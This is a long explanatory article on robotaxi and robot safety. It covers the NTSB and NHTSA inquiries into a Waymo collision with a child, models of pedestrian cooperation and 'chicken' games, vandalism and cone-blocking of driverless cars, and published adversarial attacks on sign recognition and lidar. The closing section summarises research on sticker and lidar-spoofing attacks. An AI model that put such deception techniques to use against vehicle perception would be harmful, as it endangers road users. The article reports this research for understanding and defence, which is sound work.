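A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of the five vehicles by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She walked towards the front of her vehicle and then crossed quickly between it and the large SUV waiting ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, with minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. The Waymo stopped almost at once. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later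 directed the car to the side of the road.

This sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. It corrects the first reports, which said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph. The car was 8 mph below that limit, though it had only recently turned the corner and may still have been speeding up.

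Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. The Waymo's impact speed was under 6 mph, compared with about 14 mph for the company's model of an attentive human driver. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") represents an imaginary driver who is always sober, awake and looking ahead, which no real driver manages every day. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains how the model estimates when such a driver would react.

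Older models gave drivers a fixed response time, from about 0.7 seconds for an expected event to 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Those figures came mostly from experiments in which people responded to a set signal, such as a brake light. On a real road, it is often unclear when to start measuring the response time. Waymo's model measures it from when events contradict what the driver expected, and has drivers respond quickly if the surprise is abrupt and more slowly if the situation develops gradually. The researchers fitted this timing to recordings of ordinary driving and added a model of how people brake and swerve.

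They then ran the model through reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In the simulations where the responding driver faced a conflict, NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and removed 84 per cent of the risk of serious injury. Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent and removed 93 per cent. Waymo ran these simulations itself, using a 2022 version of its software.

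The Santa Monica figure doesn't look unfair to human drivers. If the Waymo responded in 0.2 seconds and braked at 8 m/s², the girl came into view about 4.7 metres ahead of it. At 17 mph, a car covers 5.3 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a driver with one of the older fixed response times would have hit her without braking at all. With the same braking, a human driver would have hit her at Waymo's figure of 14 mph by starting to brake only about a quarter of a second later than the car did.

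### Already going slower

The main objection is to the speed at which the comparison starts. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the girl was visible. NHTSA describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles at the scene. Koopman calls a child appearing between stationary cars in such a place "a Friday at school dropoff". NIEON measures how well a driver responds once a conflict exists, but not whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand.

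Waymo's published speeds allow a rough test of how much this matters. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. For a car slowing from 17 to 6 mph, that difference is 289 − 36, or 253, which is about the same as for a car braking from 15.9 mph to a standstill. So if the girl had come into view at the same distance from a Waymo travelling at 15 mph, the car would have stopped before it reached her. This holds for any braking rate and response time, as long as they are the same in both cases. Keeping to the school-zone limit for another 40 feet or so would probably have prevented the collision.

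The 15.9 is approximate because the calculation uses rounded speeds and assumes steady braking. A slower car would also have arrived a moment later and might have missed the girl altogether. She came from the car's left and had already crossed most of its width when it hit her near its right headlight.

The modelled human responds more slowly, so would have needed a lower speed to stop in time. On the assumptions above, an attentive driver who passed the queue at 12 mph would also have stopped in time. Waymo is therefore right that its car did better than an attentive person starting from 17 mph, and Koopman is right that a careful person might have been driving more slowly. We don't know how fast careful drivers go on 24th Street at drop-off time, but an investigator could measure it.

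Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes a road user's ability to stay out of conflicts from the response once a conflict has begun, and uses NIEON to examine the response. Waymo's earlier work on the Chandler crashes also credited its software with staying out of conflicts, because it prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. Judging the Santa Monica car only by its braking leaves out this ability.

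Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports Koopman's point that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

### Clues that someone is there

The Santa Monica car could not detect the girl, but it could have predicted that children were likely to be nearby. Koopman makes the same point about a crash six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi struck a car door that a driver had just opened into its path. Zoox said contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open and moved over or slowed down, as people do just after watching someone park.

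Other people's behaviour can also be a clue that someone or something is hidden. Late in 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over a well-known neighbourhood cat called KitKat, which had been sitting underneath it for several seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times, a woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. The car's body hid the cat, but critics said a human driver would have seen the woman and realised something was wrong.

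A planner can use such clues to decide where to assume a hidden person. The car would crawl along every street if the planner assumed one at every edge, and would take no extra care near schools if it assumed none. Most designers will want something in between, such as assuming that a hidden child runs faster or appears more often near a school at half past eight. But a planner that ignores improbable hidden people loses its worst-case guarantee. It needs an estimate of how often children step out at a given place and hour, which is hard to measure because the behaviour is rare. Koopman suggested that Waymo could have avoided school scenes entirely, which would not require this estimate, but the car was there because a passenger had asked to go to the school.

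### What the investigators are asking

Two federal agencies are examining the crash. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's driving system. The central question in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) is whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency also plans to examine what the car did after the impact and how the system is meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas", which would include the 40 feet beyond the end of the 15 mph zone.

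NHTSA later asked Waymo how many times each car had driven through a school zone, how the company maps these zones and determines their speed limits, and how the software recognises children and groups of children. It also requested video and a rendering of the paths the software had predicted for people nearby. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers are blank, so outsiders still can't tell whether the car was supposed to slow down for the school.

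The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. Its account of 3 March is still preliminary. Reuters reported no finding when it mentioned the NHTSA case on 9 November, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The answer could affect more than one company. Suryana and colleagues note that United Nations guidelines already compare automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" driver in situations such as another vehicle cutting in or braking ahead. Everyone benefits if the car responds well in those situations. But slowing down for a child who is probably not there delays the traffic behind, and a benchmark of reaction times can't determine how much delay is acceptable.

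### Robots that freeze

Robots among pedestrians face this problem in a more extreme form, because people are close to them on all sides. A delivery robot at the edge of a busy station hall might draw a region around each person to cover everywhere they could be over the next few seconds. The regions grow until they overlap and block every route across the hall. The robot then stops or shuffles back and forth, even though people beside it are walking through the same crowd without difficulty.

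Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. They argued that better forecasts of each person would not solve it, though engineers had usually blamed the size of the regions and tried to shrink them with such forecasts. If three people, each half a metre across, walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide, the gaps between them and beside the walls are about 38 centimetres each. A robot half a metre wide does not fit through any gap, even if it knows exactly where each person is heading. A human would get through because two of the three would each move 15 centimetres aside, opening a gap of 68 centimetres.

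Their remedy was to forecast everyone's path together, with the robot as one of the walkers. In simplified form, the probability of a combination of paths is

p(robot, people) ∝ p(robot) × p(person 1) × … × p(person n) × ψ.

The first factors describe where each would go if alone. The last factor, ψ, represents people's tendency to avoid each other. It is close to 1 if all the paths stay well apart and close to 0 if any two nearly touch. The robot then looks for the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in it.

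A small example shows how much ψ can change a prediction. Suppose that, judged from her movements alone, a woman walking towards the robot has a 90 per cent chance of continuing straight on and a 10 per cent chance of stepping aside. The robot considers driving straight ahead, and ψ is 0.01 if they collide and 1 if she steps aside. Multiplying each probability by ψ gives weights of 0.009 and 0.1, so the predicted probability that she will step aside rises to about 92 per cent. She has done nothing to cause this rise, which comes entirely from the low value of ψ for a collision.

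That is usually true, and it is why people get through crowds, but it is a new assumption about their behaviour. It requires the woman to have noticed the robot and to be able and willing to move. If she is looking at her phone or is blind, the model may still arrive at 92 per cent unless someone has given it a way to detect this. A reachable set would have covered her whatever she was doing.

The best evidence that assuming cooperation helps comes from 488 runs of a robot in a crowded university cafeteria, which Trautman, Krause and two colleagues published in 2015. At densities approaching one person per square metre, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. Modelling cooperation therefore improved both safety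 and speed, at least among diners who could see the robot and had no reason to obstruct it.

### What a more assertive planner costs

A recent experiment applied a similar idea to a car and a pedestrian. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, gave the car a simple model of how a pedestrian decides to cross. It compares how long the car will take to reach the crossing point with how long the pedestrian will take, and calls the difference T. The pedestrian's predicted speed is

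speed = w / (1 + e^(c − T)),

where w is a normal walking speed of about 1.4 m/s and c is now a measure of the pedestrian's caution. For someone with c = 2, the predicted speed is 1.2 m/s if the car would arrive four seconds later than the pedestrian, and under 0.2 m/s if both would arrive together. Because T depends on the car's own speed, the planner can work out that slowing down will encourage the person to cross and that keeping going will encourage them to wait. It then chooses the acceleration that best balances comfort, progress and distance from the pedestrian.

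Varga and colleagues tested the planner on 25 people in a motion-tracked simulator, where a projector showed the street and participants could walk, hesitate or stop as they liked. They compared it with a simpler controller that used fixed rules to respond to the pedestrian's intention, and with a cautious one that did not model interaction. The two intention-aware controllers generally completed the encounter faster, and participants tended to prefer them. Both controllers also left smaller safety margins, measured in distance and in time to a collision. On most measures, the planner performed no differently from the fixed-rule controller.

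The gain in speed thus came at least partly from a smaller safety margin. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often real pedestrians do something the model doesn't predict, which a simulator study of 25 people cannot establish. The participants also knew that the projected car could not hurt them, which may have made them bolder than they would be on a street. Varga and colleagues warn that controlled experiments can miss rare behaviour that matters for safety, although they let participants move freely to reduce this problem.

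A designer can combine the two approaches by using a cooperative model to choose the route and a worst-case check to keep an emergency stop available. The robot may then plan on the woman with the phone stepping aside, but it moves slowly enough to stop if she doesn't. At walking pace this barely slows the robot, since a robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops within about half a metre. The check removes most of the danger in a wrong guess about cooperation, but the robot still can't move on until people make room, and anyone who learns that it always stops can block it.

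## How people exploit, block and damage cautious machines

People save a few seconds by stepping in front of a car that always stops. How many try this depends on how sure they are that the car will stop, and game theory can be used to calculate how sure they need to be.

### The game of chicken at the kerb

In the game of *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argues that a pedestrian and a car play a similar game when they meet at a crosswalk. Each can go or wait. The table uses invented numbers to show how many seconds each loses, with the pedestrian's loss first.

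| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 4 | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 |

Whoever lets the other pass loses four seconds. If both wait, they hesitate for a second before one of them sets off, and each loses three seconds on average. A collision is as bad for either side as losing a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

If the car goes with probability p, the pedestrian loses an average of 1,000,000p seconds by stepping out and 3 + p seconds by waiting. Stepping out is therefore better only if p is below about three in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver that far, because some drivers are drunk or looking at a phone. This fits Millard-Ball's observation that pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way.

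If everyone knows that a car always yields, p is zero and only the first column of the table applies. A pedestrian loses three seconds by waiting and nothing by stepping out, so anyone in a hurry will step out every time, without being reckless or wishing anyone harm. Millard-Ball writes that riding in such a car would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Automated cars could also cut in front of each other, since the other car would always brake.

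Millard-Ball treats pedestrians taking advantage of cautious cars as only partly a problem. A city could keep the cars moving by fencing off pavements and fining jaywalkers, or it could give its central streets to pedestrians.

The argument holds only if the car has enough room to stop. Someone who steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph is still taking a serious risk, so cautious cars are easiest to exploit on slow streets with a clear view. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports from Millard-Ball's paper. While most traffic has human drivers, someone who guesses wrong may step in front of a driver who isn't looking.

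### A vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield

One proposed answer is a vehicle that usually yields but occasionally does not. *Sequential Chicken*, a model Charles Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates how often the vehicle should refuse to yield. The model divides the paths of the pedestrian and the vehicle into squares, numbered down to 0 where the paths cross. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They collide if both end a turn in either of the last two squares, 1 and 0.

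Suppose the vehicle is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away. The value of their position, V(y, x), is what each can expect if both play as well as possible from there. It is the value of a two-by-two game with four possible outcomes:

V(y−1, x−1), V(y−1, x−2), V(y−2, x−1) and V(y−2, x−2).

A computer starts from the positions where the outcome is certain and works backwards.

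Three squares out, the players collide if both go fast. If both go slow, they end up two squares out, where every possible move takes both into the collision zone because the model has no option to stop. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of the other without knowing what the other will do, and each goes slow with a probability of about one half. Further away, the players still have time to resolve the conflict, so the probability of yielding starts low and rises as they approach. It never reaches certainty, which makes the vehicle's threat credible. Once one player goes slow and the other goes fast, the faster one passes first.

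Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real vehicle for the first time. They asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small one-seat car that changed its speed according to the model. The car could go no faster than 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to place one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. The researchers had to hide pedestrians from the car's ordinary obstacle avoidance, which would have interfered with the game. A person on board held down a switch and could cut power to the motors by letting go.

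In 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, the car and the pedestrian were on course to collide. The pedestrians won 57 per cent of these contests, but that figure means little by itself because the experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. A more useful result is that the share of pedestrians who had yielded rose from almost none at 4 metres from the collision point to nearly everyone close to it, and the model's curve matched this rise well. Within the last metre, the model predicted that about half of the remaining pedestrians would yield on each turn, but nearly all of them did.

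The curve fitted best on the assumption that participants would give up only three seconds to avoid a collision. People would presumably give up far more time to avoid a real crash, but a bump at 0.2 metres per second would hardly hurt. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding the discomfort of a machine coming too close. If so, a slow robot might hold its place in a crowd without threatening to injure anyone.

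The experiment did not include a car that always yielded, so it can't show whether the threat made people more willing to wait. It did provide a little evidence for Millard-Ball's argument. The person on board made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the switch and would not have behaved so aggressively without that protection.

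### Pedestrians who hang back

Other evidence suggests that people are more careful around automated cars. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used traffic recordings from six American cities to find near-collisions between pedestrians and vehicles. They found 411 with the sensor-laden test car that made the recordings and 2,404 with other vehicles. Pedestrians averaged 1.08 metres per second in the encounters with the test car and 1.28 in the others.

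The researchers then trained one model of pedestrian behaviour on each set and used the two models to generate 29,934 dangerous encounters of each kind. The simulated pedestrians gave way in 46 per cent of the avoidance events with automated cars and 37 per cent of those with human-driven ones.

These percentages come from simulated pedestrians, not from counts of people on a street, and the two simulated groups faced different vehicle movements. Vehicles gave way in the remaining events, which made up 54 per cent of the total for automated cars and 63 per cent for human-driven cars. The test car apparently stopped less readily than other traffic, so pedestrians had little reason to think it would always stop for them. There was probably also a person in the driver's seat.

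So the two findings may be compatible. Millard-Ball describes people who already know what the car will do, while most people in the recordings had probably never encountered such a car. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* compares tourists in Rome, who hesitate and then dash across the road, with residents, who walk calmly into the same traffic because they know how local drivers behave. People would be cautious around unfamiliar cars at first, and less so over time if the cars reliably stopped.

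Speed and purpose probably matter too. A person may wait for an automated car on a fast road but walk out in front of the same car in a queue of traffic. An average also hides the few people who behave very differently from everyone else. The best test would be to count how often people step out at the same crossings over several years, as robotaxis become familiar. Waymo's cars record such encounters every day, so the company could publish the counts by city and year.

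### What a traffic cone can do

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel published a video showing how to disable Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group was campaigning against the expansion of both services (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

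Some residents had complaints that went beyond dislike of the technology. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments to the California regulator deciding whether robotaxis could charge fares in the city. People described cars that stopped without reason, blocked emergency vehicles or behaved confusingly at crossings. Nordhoff argues that companies should treat resistance as a possible sign of legitimate concerns. The comments can't show how common each complaint was, because people chose whether to write. The automatic count is also unreliable, because it found no sentences about illegal driving even though Nordhoff quotes several.

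A cone can stop an autonomous car because the car follows a rule that protects people. Road workers use cones to close a lane where they are digging or where a crash has just happened, often before any map shows the closure, and a car that drove past them could kill someone. After California's freeway ban, Waymo can hardly make its cars less cautious around closures. But a cone doesn't show who put it there, so anyone with one can stop a car when there is no reason to close the road.

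It is also hard to program the car to ignore pranks, because driving past a genuine cone can do far more harm than waiting at a fake one. Suppose that passing a genuine cone leads to a serious crash once in 100 times, and that such a crash is again as bad as losing a million seconds. Passing a genuine cone is then as bad, on average, as losing 10,000 seconds. If waiting at a fake one wastes ten minutes, the car should move only when it is at least 94 per cent sure that the cone is a prank, so a prankster needs to create only a little doubt to keep it waiting.

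Software could more easily recognise a cone on the bonnet as interference, because road workers don't close lanes that way. But the cone may block a sensor that the car needs to drive safely, so someone still has to remove it.

### The man with the eggs in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. By late November, the company had linked one man to about 30 attacks on its cars there. He would stop a Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, put traffic cones around the Waymo and throw eggs at it. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that the Corolla belonged to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers, which hints at a motive but doesn't establish one.

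Waymo reported seven of the incidents to the police and sought charges. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, a deputy district attorney found that criminal charges were not appropriate and called it a civil matter. A spokesman for the office explained, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." But prosecutors are still collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop the man, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026).

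The size of the loss is unclear. Most reports put Waymo's costs at about $2,000 in total, or less than $70 per incident. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 attacks. Waymo argues that taking cars out of service for cleaning is a form of damage.

The prosecutors' reason concerns the eggs' effect on the cars, but most of the harm came from blocking the cars. At least one had a passenger, who told the New York Times that he felt safe and didn't think the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Another passenger might have been frightened or on the way to a hospital. A law that measures the offence by repair costs barely accounts for fear or delay, and it leaves people free to keep trapping cars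 as long as they avoid damaging them.

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism for attacks on Waymo cars. Three of the counts alleged damage of more than $400, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. In one incident, he allegedly dived onto a car's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors. The complaint also accused him of stamping on a car until its windscreen caved in, while a passenger was inside.

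### Passengers in a car that cannot leave

People have attacked driverless cars for as long as companies have tested them in public. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked Waymo's cars at least two dozen times in the two years after the company began testing there in 2017, throwing rocks and trying to force the cars off the road. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, crowds set several Waymos on fire. Each car cost an estimated $150,000 to $200,000 (Fortune, 2025).

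The cars' cameras sometimes help identify a suspect. In June 2024, someone slashed the tyres of 17 Waymos in San Francisco over three days, some with riders on board. Video from the cars led to a woman's arrest, and she pleaded not guilty, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Woman tire-slashed 17 robotaxis, prosecutors say. But Waymo was watching* (2024). Such recordings help only after an attack, and the company controls them.

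In May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco late at night and shattered the windscreen while a passenger sat in the front passenger seat. He said he was trapped for about ten minutes, couldn't sound the horn and couldn't get customer service to move the car. Waymo later refused to give him the video. The police recorded the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. This is the passenger's account, and Waymo may have a different explanation for why the car didn't move.

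His account is plausible given how remote help works. Waymo's remote assistants answer the software's questions about a scene and can suggest a path, but they don't normally steer the car, and it still checks the suggested path for obstacles. They can also talk to the passenger and call the police. If attackers stand in front of the car, every path forward leads through a person, so the check that protects pedestrians also stops the car from driving the passenger away. A human driver might have edged forward and relied on the attackers to move.

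### Children and robots

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić and three colleagues, describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who found they could stop a robot by standing in its way. Many kept blocking it after it politely asked them to let it through. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

The researchers used these observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs. The risk was higher when children had been with the robot for a while, few other people were nearby and no adult was close. The robot measured people's height and treated anyone shorter than about 1.4 metres as a child. It estimated the risk of abuse along different routes by combining the model with a simulation of how the people around it would move. When the risk was high, it headed for a place with more adults. In trials in the shopping centre, this reduced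 abuse.

The method depends on adults who will restrain their children, or at least make them feel watched. It would not have helped in Denver, where a grown man blocked the cars. A guide robot that moves away from children also serves fewer of them. And children may learn to enjoy chasing it, so the statistics from the first weeks would no longer describe their behaviour.

Robots that work outdoors alone have fared worse. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia tore apart hitchBOT, a robot that relied on strangers to carry it across the country. Two years later, people in San Francisco threw a tarpaulin over a security robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. They had little money and no technical equipment, but the sauce was as effective as the traffic cones people use to stop driverless cars. People also try to steal delivery robots. In Los Angeles, police used video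 from a Serve Robotics machine to arrest two people who had tried to take it, and a court convicted them.

Starship Technologies made its small delivery robots screech when someone picks them up. The noise attracts attention and does no harm. Some researchers have gone further and proposed robots that seem to be in pain. Marieke Wieringa, who has studied people's reactions to such robots, warns that companies could use the same trick to manipulate customers, for example with a virtual pet that looks distressed until its owner pays to feed it.

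### What each remedy puts at risk

A more assertive car would discourage people from stepping out, but even a very small chance of refusing to yield adds up across a fleet. In the example at the start, a pedestrian stops gaining from stepping out once the car refuses to yield about three times in a million. Waymo's cars give 500,000 rides a week, so if someone still stepped out once per ride, the cars would deliberately hit one or two people every week. The Conversation finds it hard to see how a policy of occasionally running into people could be legally or morally acceptable.

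Milder forms of assertiveness, such as creeping forward or passing closer, are easier to justify. But they still reduce the safety margin for people who are blind, confused or looking the other way, and who were never trying to take advantage of the car. That risk may be acceptable for a delivery robot moving at walking pace. A two-tonne car should creep forward only if it can still stop, and only at speeds too low to injure anyone it touches.

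Remote staff can deal with situations that the software can't interpret, such as a cone with no roadworks behind it. But they can be wrong, as Waymo's assistant was about the school bus in Austin, and there can be too few of them. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped. The company said a surge in requests had delayed answers from its remote staff. Anyone who can trigger requests from many cars at once could cause the same delay on purpose.

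A city could make it an offence to deliberately immobilise an occupied vehicle, whether or not the vehicle is damaged. Such a law would cover the Denver case, but it would also cover protesters who object to the cars for good reasons, and enforcement would rely on cameras that many residents already regard as surveillance. Stricter jaywalking rules would shift the burden from the companies to pedestrians, and fences would do so more permanently. The Conversation points out that a city willing to separate people from traffic could do so now, with much less need for automated cars.

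Changing the car's design avoids some of these problems. Removing logos and hiding the sensors would leave pedestrians unsure whether a human was driving and restore some of their old caution. But it would also deprive careful people of useful information, including police officers who need to know that nobody in the car will respond to a shout. Companies could keep cars away from places where attacks are common, but residents there would lose the service because of what a few people did.

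Passengers could have more control. A button that made the car push forward would have helped the man in San Francisco, but another passenger could use it to drive into a crowd. A working horn and a direct line to someone with authority to act would be much safer. Software that recognises an attack early and drives off before anyone blocks the car would also be much safer, but it would sometimes raise false alarms. A car that leaves whenever a stranger approaches will sometimes abandon the passenger it came to collect.

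## Deceiving a machine through what its sensors see

Deception makes a car's software misread the road. The software may label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or fail to detect a pedestrian in the lidar data. When someone blocks a car with a traffic cone, by contrast, the software usually recognises the cone correctly. Deception can do much more harm than obstruction because the car may keep moving when it should stop, but it is also harder to carry out.

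### Why a few stickers can change the answer

A camera image reaches the software as a list of brightness values. A classifier combines these values into a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts how the classifier combines the values until it labels example pictures correctly, but does not require it to rely on the features people look for, such as the eight sides and four letters of a stop sign.

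In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels' brightness. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and every pixel changes by one unit of brightness, too little for a person to notice. If dirt or camera noise causes the changes, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 100. If someone chooses the direction of each change to match the pixel's weight, the score moves by 10,000. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small. Testing a classifier on dirty signs is therefore a poor way to predict how it will handle a pattern that someone has chosen.

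*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) explains why a pattern that works on one digital picture may fail on a street. The camera's distance and angle change as a car approaches, and the light varies. Cameras can't record very faint changes, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and nobody controls the background behind a sign. A fixed pattern that works despite all of this must be bold enough for people to see. The researchers made theirs look like graffiti, which most passers-by would ignore.

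Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photo. When they filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames.

No car acted on the classifier's answers, and the conditions favoured the researchers, who had built the classifier themselves and had full access to it. They also cropped each picture by hand, so the software only had to name the sign, not find it. With less careful cropping, the average success rate was about 70 per cent. Some of the mistakes were narrow. In one picture, the classifier gave "speed limit" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

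### Altered signs and cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported attacks that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. One car can't show how common the weakness is, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. These were ordinary cars that display road signs to the driver, not robotaxis.

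Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed their stickers using publicly available models and then checked whether they also worked on cars. They used three published methods, including Eykholt's, on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They ran each test at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on a sunny afternoon. Of the 30 combinations they tried, two hid the sign from the car in all three runs and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

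The low average is less reassuring for owners of one of the four models, because both successful attacks hid the stop sign from that model. One of these attacks used Eykholt's method, which had carried over between laboratory models less than 20 per cent of the time. An adversary doesn't pick cars at random, and a pattern that works on one car will presumably work on every car with the same software.

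Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs may explain many of the failures. Three of the four models remembered a sign after it had been in view for one second. They still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only when the car passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If a deception succeeds with probability x in each of m separate moments, the chances are

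hidden sign: xᵐ  false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each of five moments, a hidden sign stays hidden through all five about 3 per cent of the time, while a false sign registers at least once about 97 per cent of the time.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model that failed had it and the only model without it resisted every sticker. The formula also treats the moments as independent, although a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 18 too. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the real cars, so we don't know whether false signs would be that much easier.

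A self-driving car that misses a stop sign will not necessarily crash. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that the car will still sense cross traffic and brake for it. This works only if the car detects the other vehicle in time.

### Missing people and false walls

Stickers on a sign affect lidar less because it relies on its own laser pulses. But another laser can overwrite the returning pulses, making real objects disappear or adding false ones. Researchers call this *spoofing*. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that simply adding false points did not create an obstacle in Baidu's Apollo driving software. Five years later, a study of nine commercial lidars found weaknesses in both older and newer generations, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object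 spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

The most realistic tests are in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane, while a roadside device interfered with the lidar. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

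The results were less clear for a newer lidar that marks its pulses so that it can reject other light. When the car was 20 to 30 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time both with and without interference, so the test shows almost nothing about the effect of interference at that range. Beyond 50 metres, the software always found the pedestrian without interference and never with it.

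Sato and colleagues also tested a small self-driving vehicle that used an older lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without interference, but drove into it at 5 km/h with interference. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle brake from 15 km/h to a stop and stay stopped for as long as the interference lasted. Creating the false wall required a lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and many newer lidars vary their timing at random. The researchers had no site where they could safely test a self-driving vehicle at higher speeds.

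Other methods don't use a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to hide objects from a lidar or add false ones, and studied the effects on Autoware and in a driving simulator. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 PhantomLiDAR cross modality signal injection attacks against LiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that could add points, remove them or switch the sensor off, in tests of five commercial lidars.

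Cameras can also measure distance incorrectly. A pair of cameras measures depth by matching the same point in both pictures, but a repeating pattern can produce several equally good matches. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can make an obstacle appear at the wrong distance, which could cause a sudden manoeuvre or a collision.

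Several conditions must be met before a sensor error causes a crash. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, removing an object from lidar data leads to a collision if the interference is nearly continuous, the object is close and the software gives more weight to the lidar than to other sensors.

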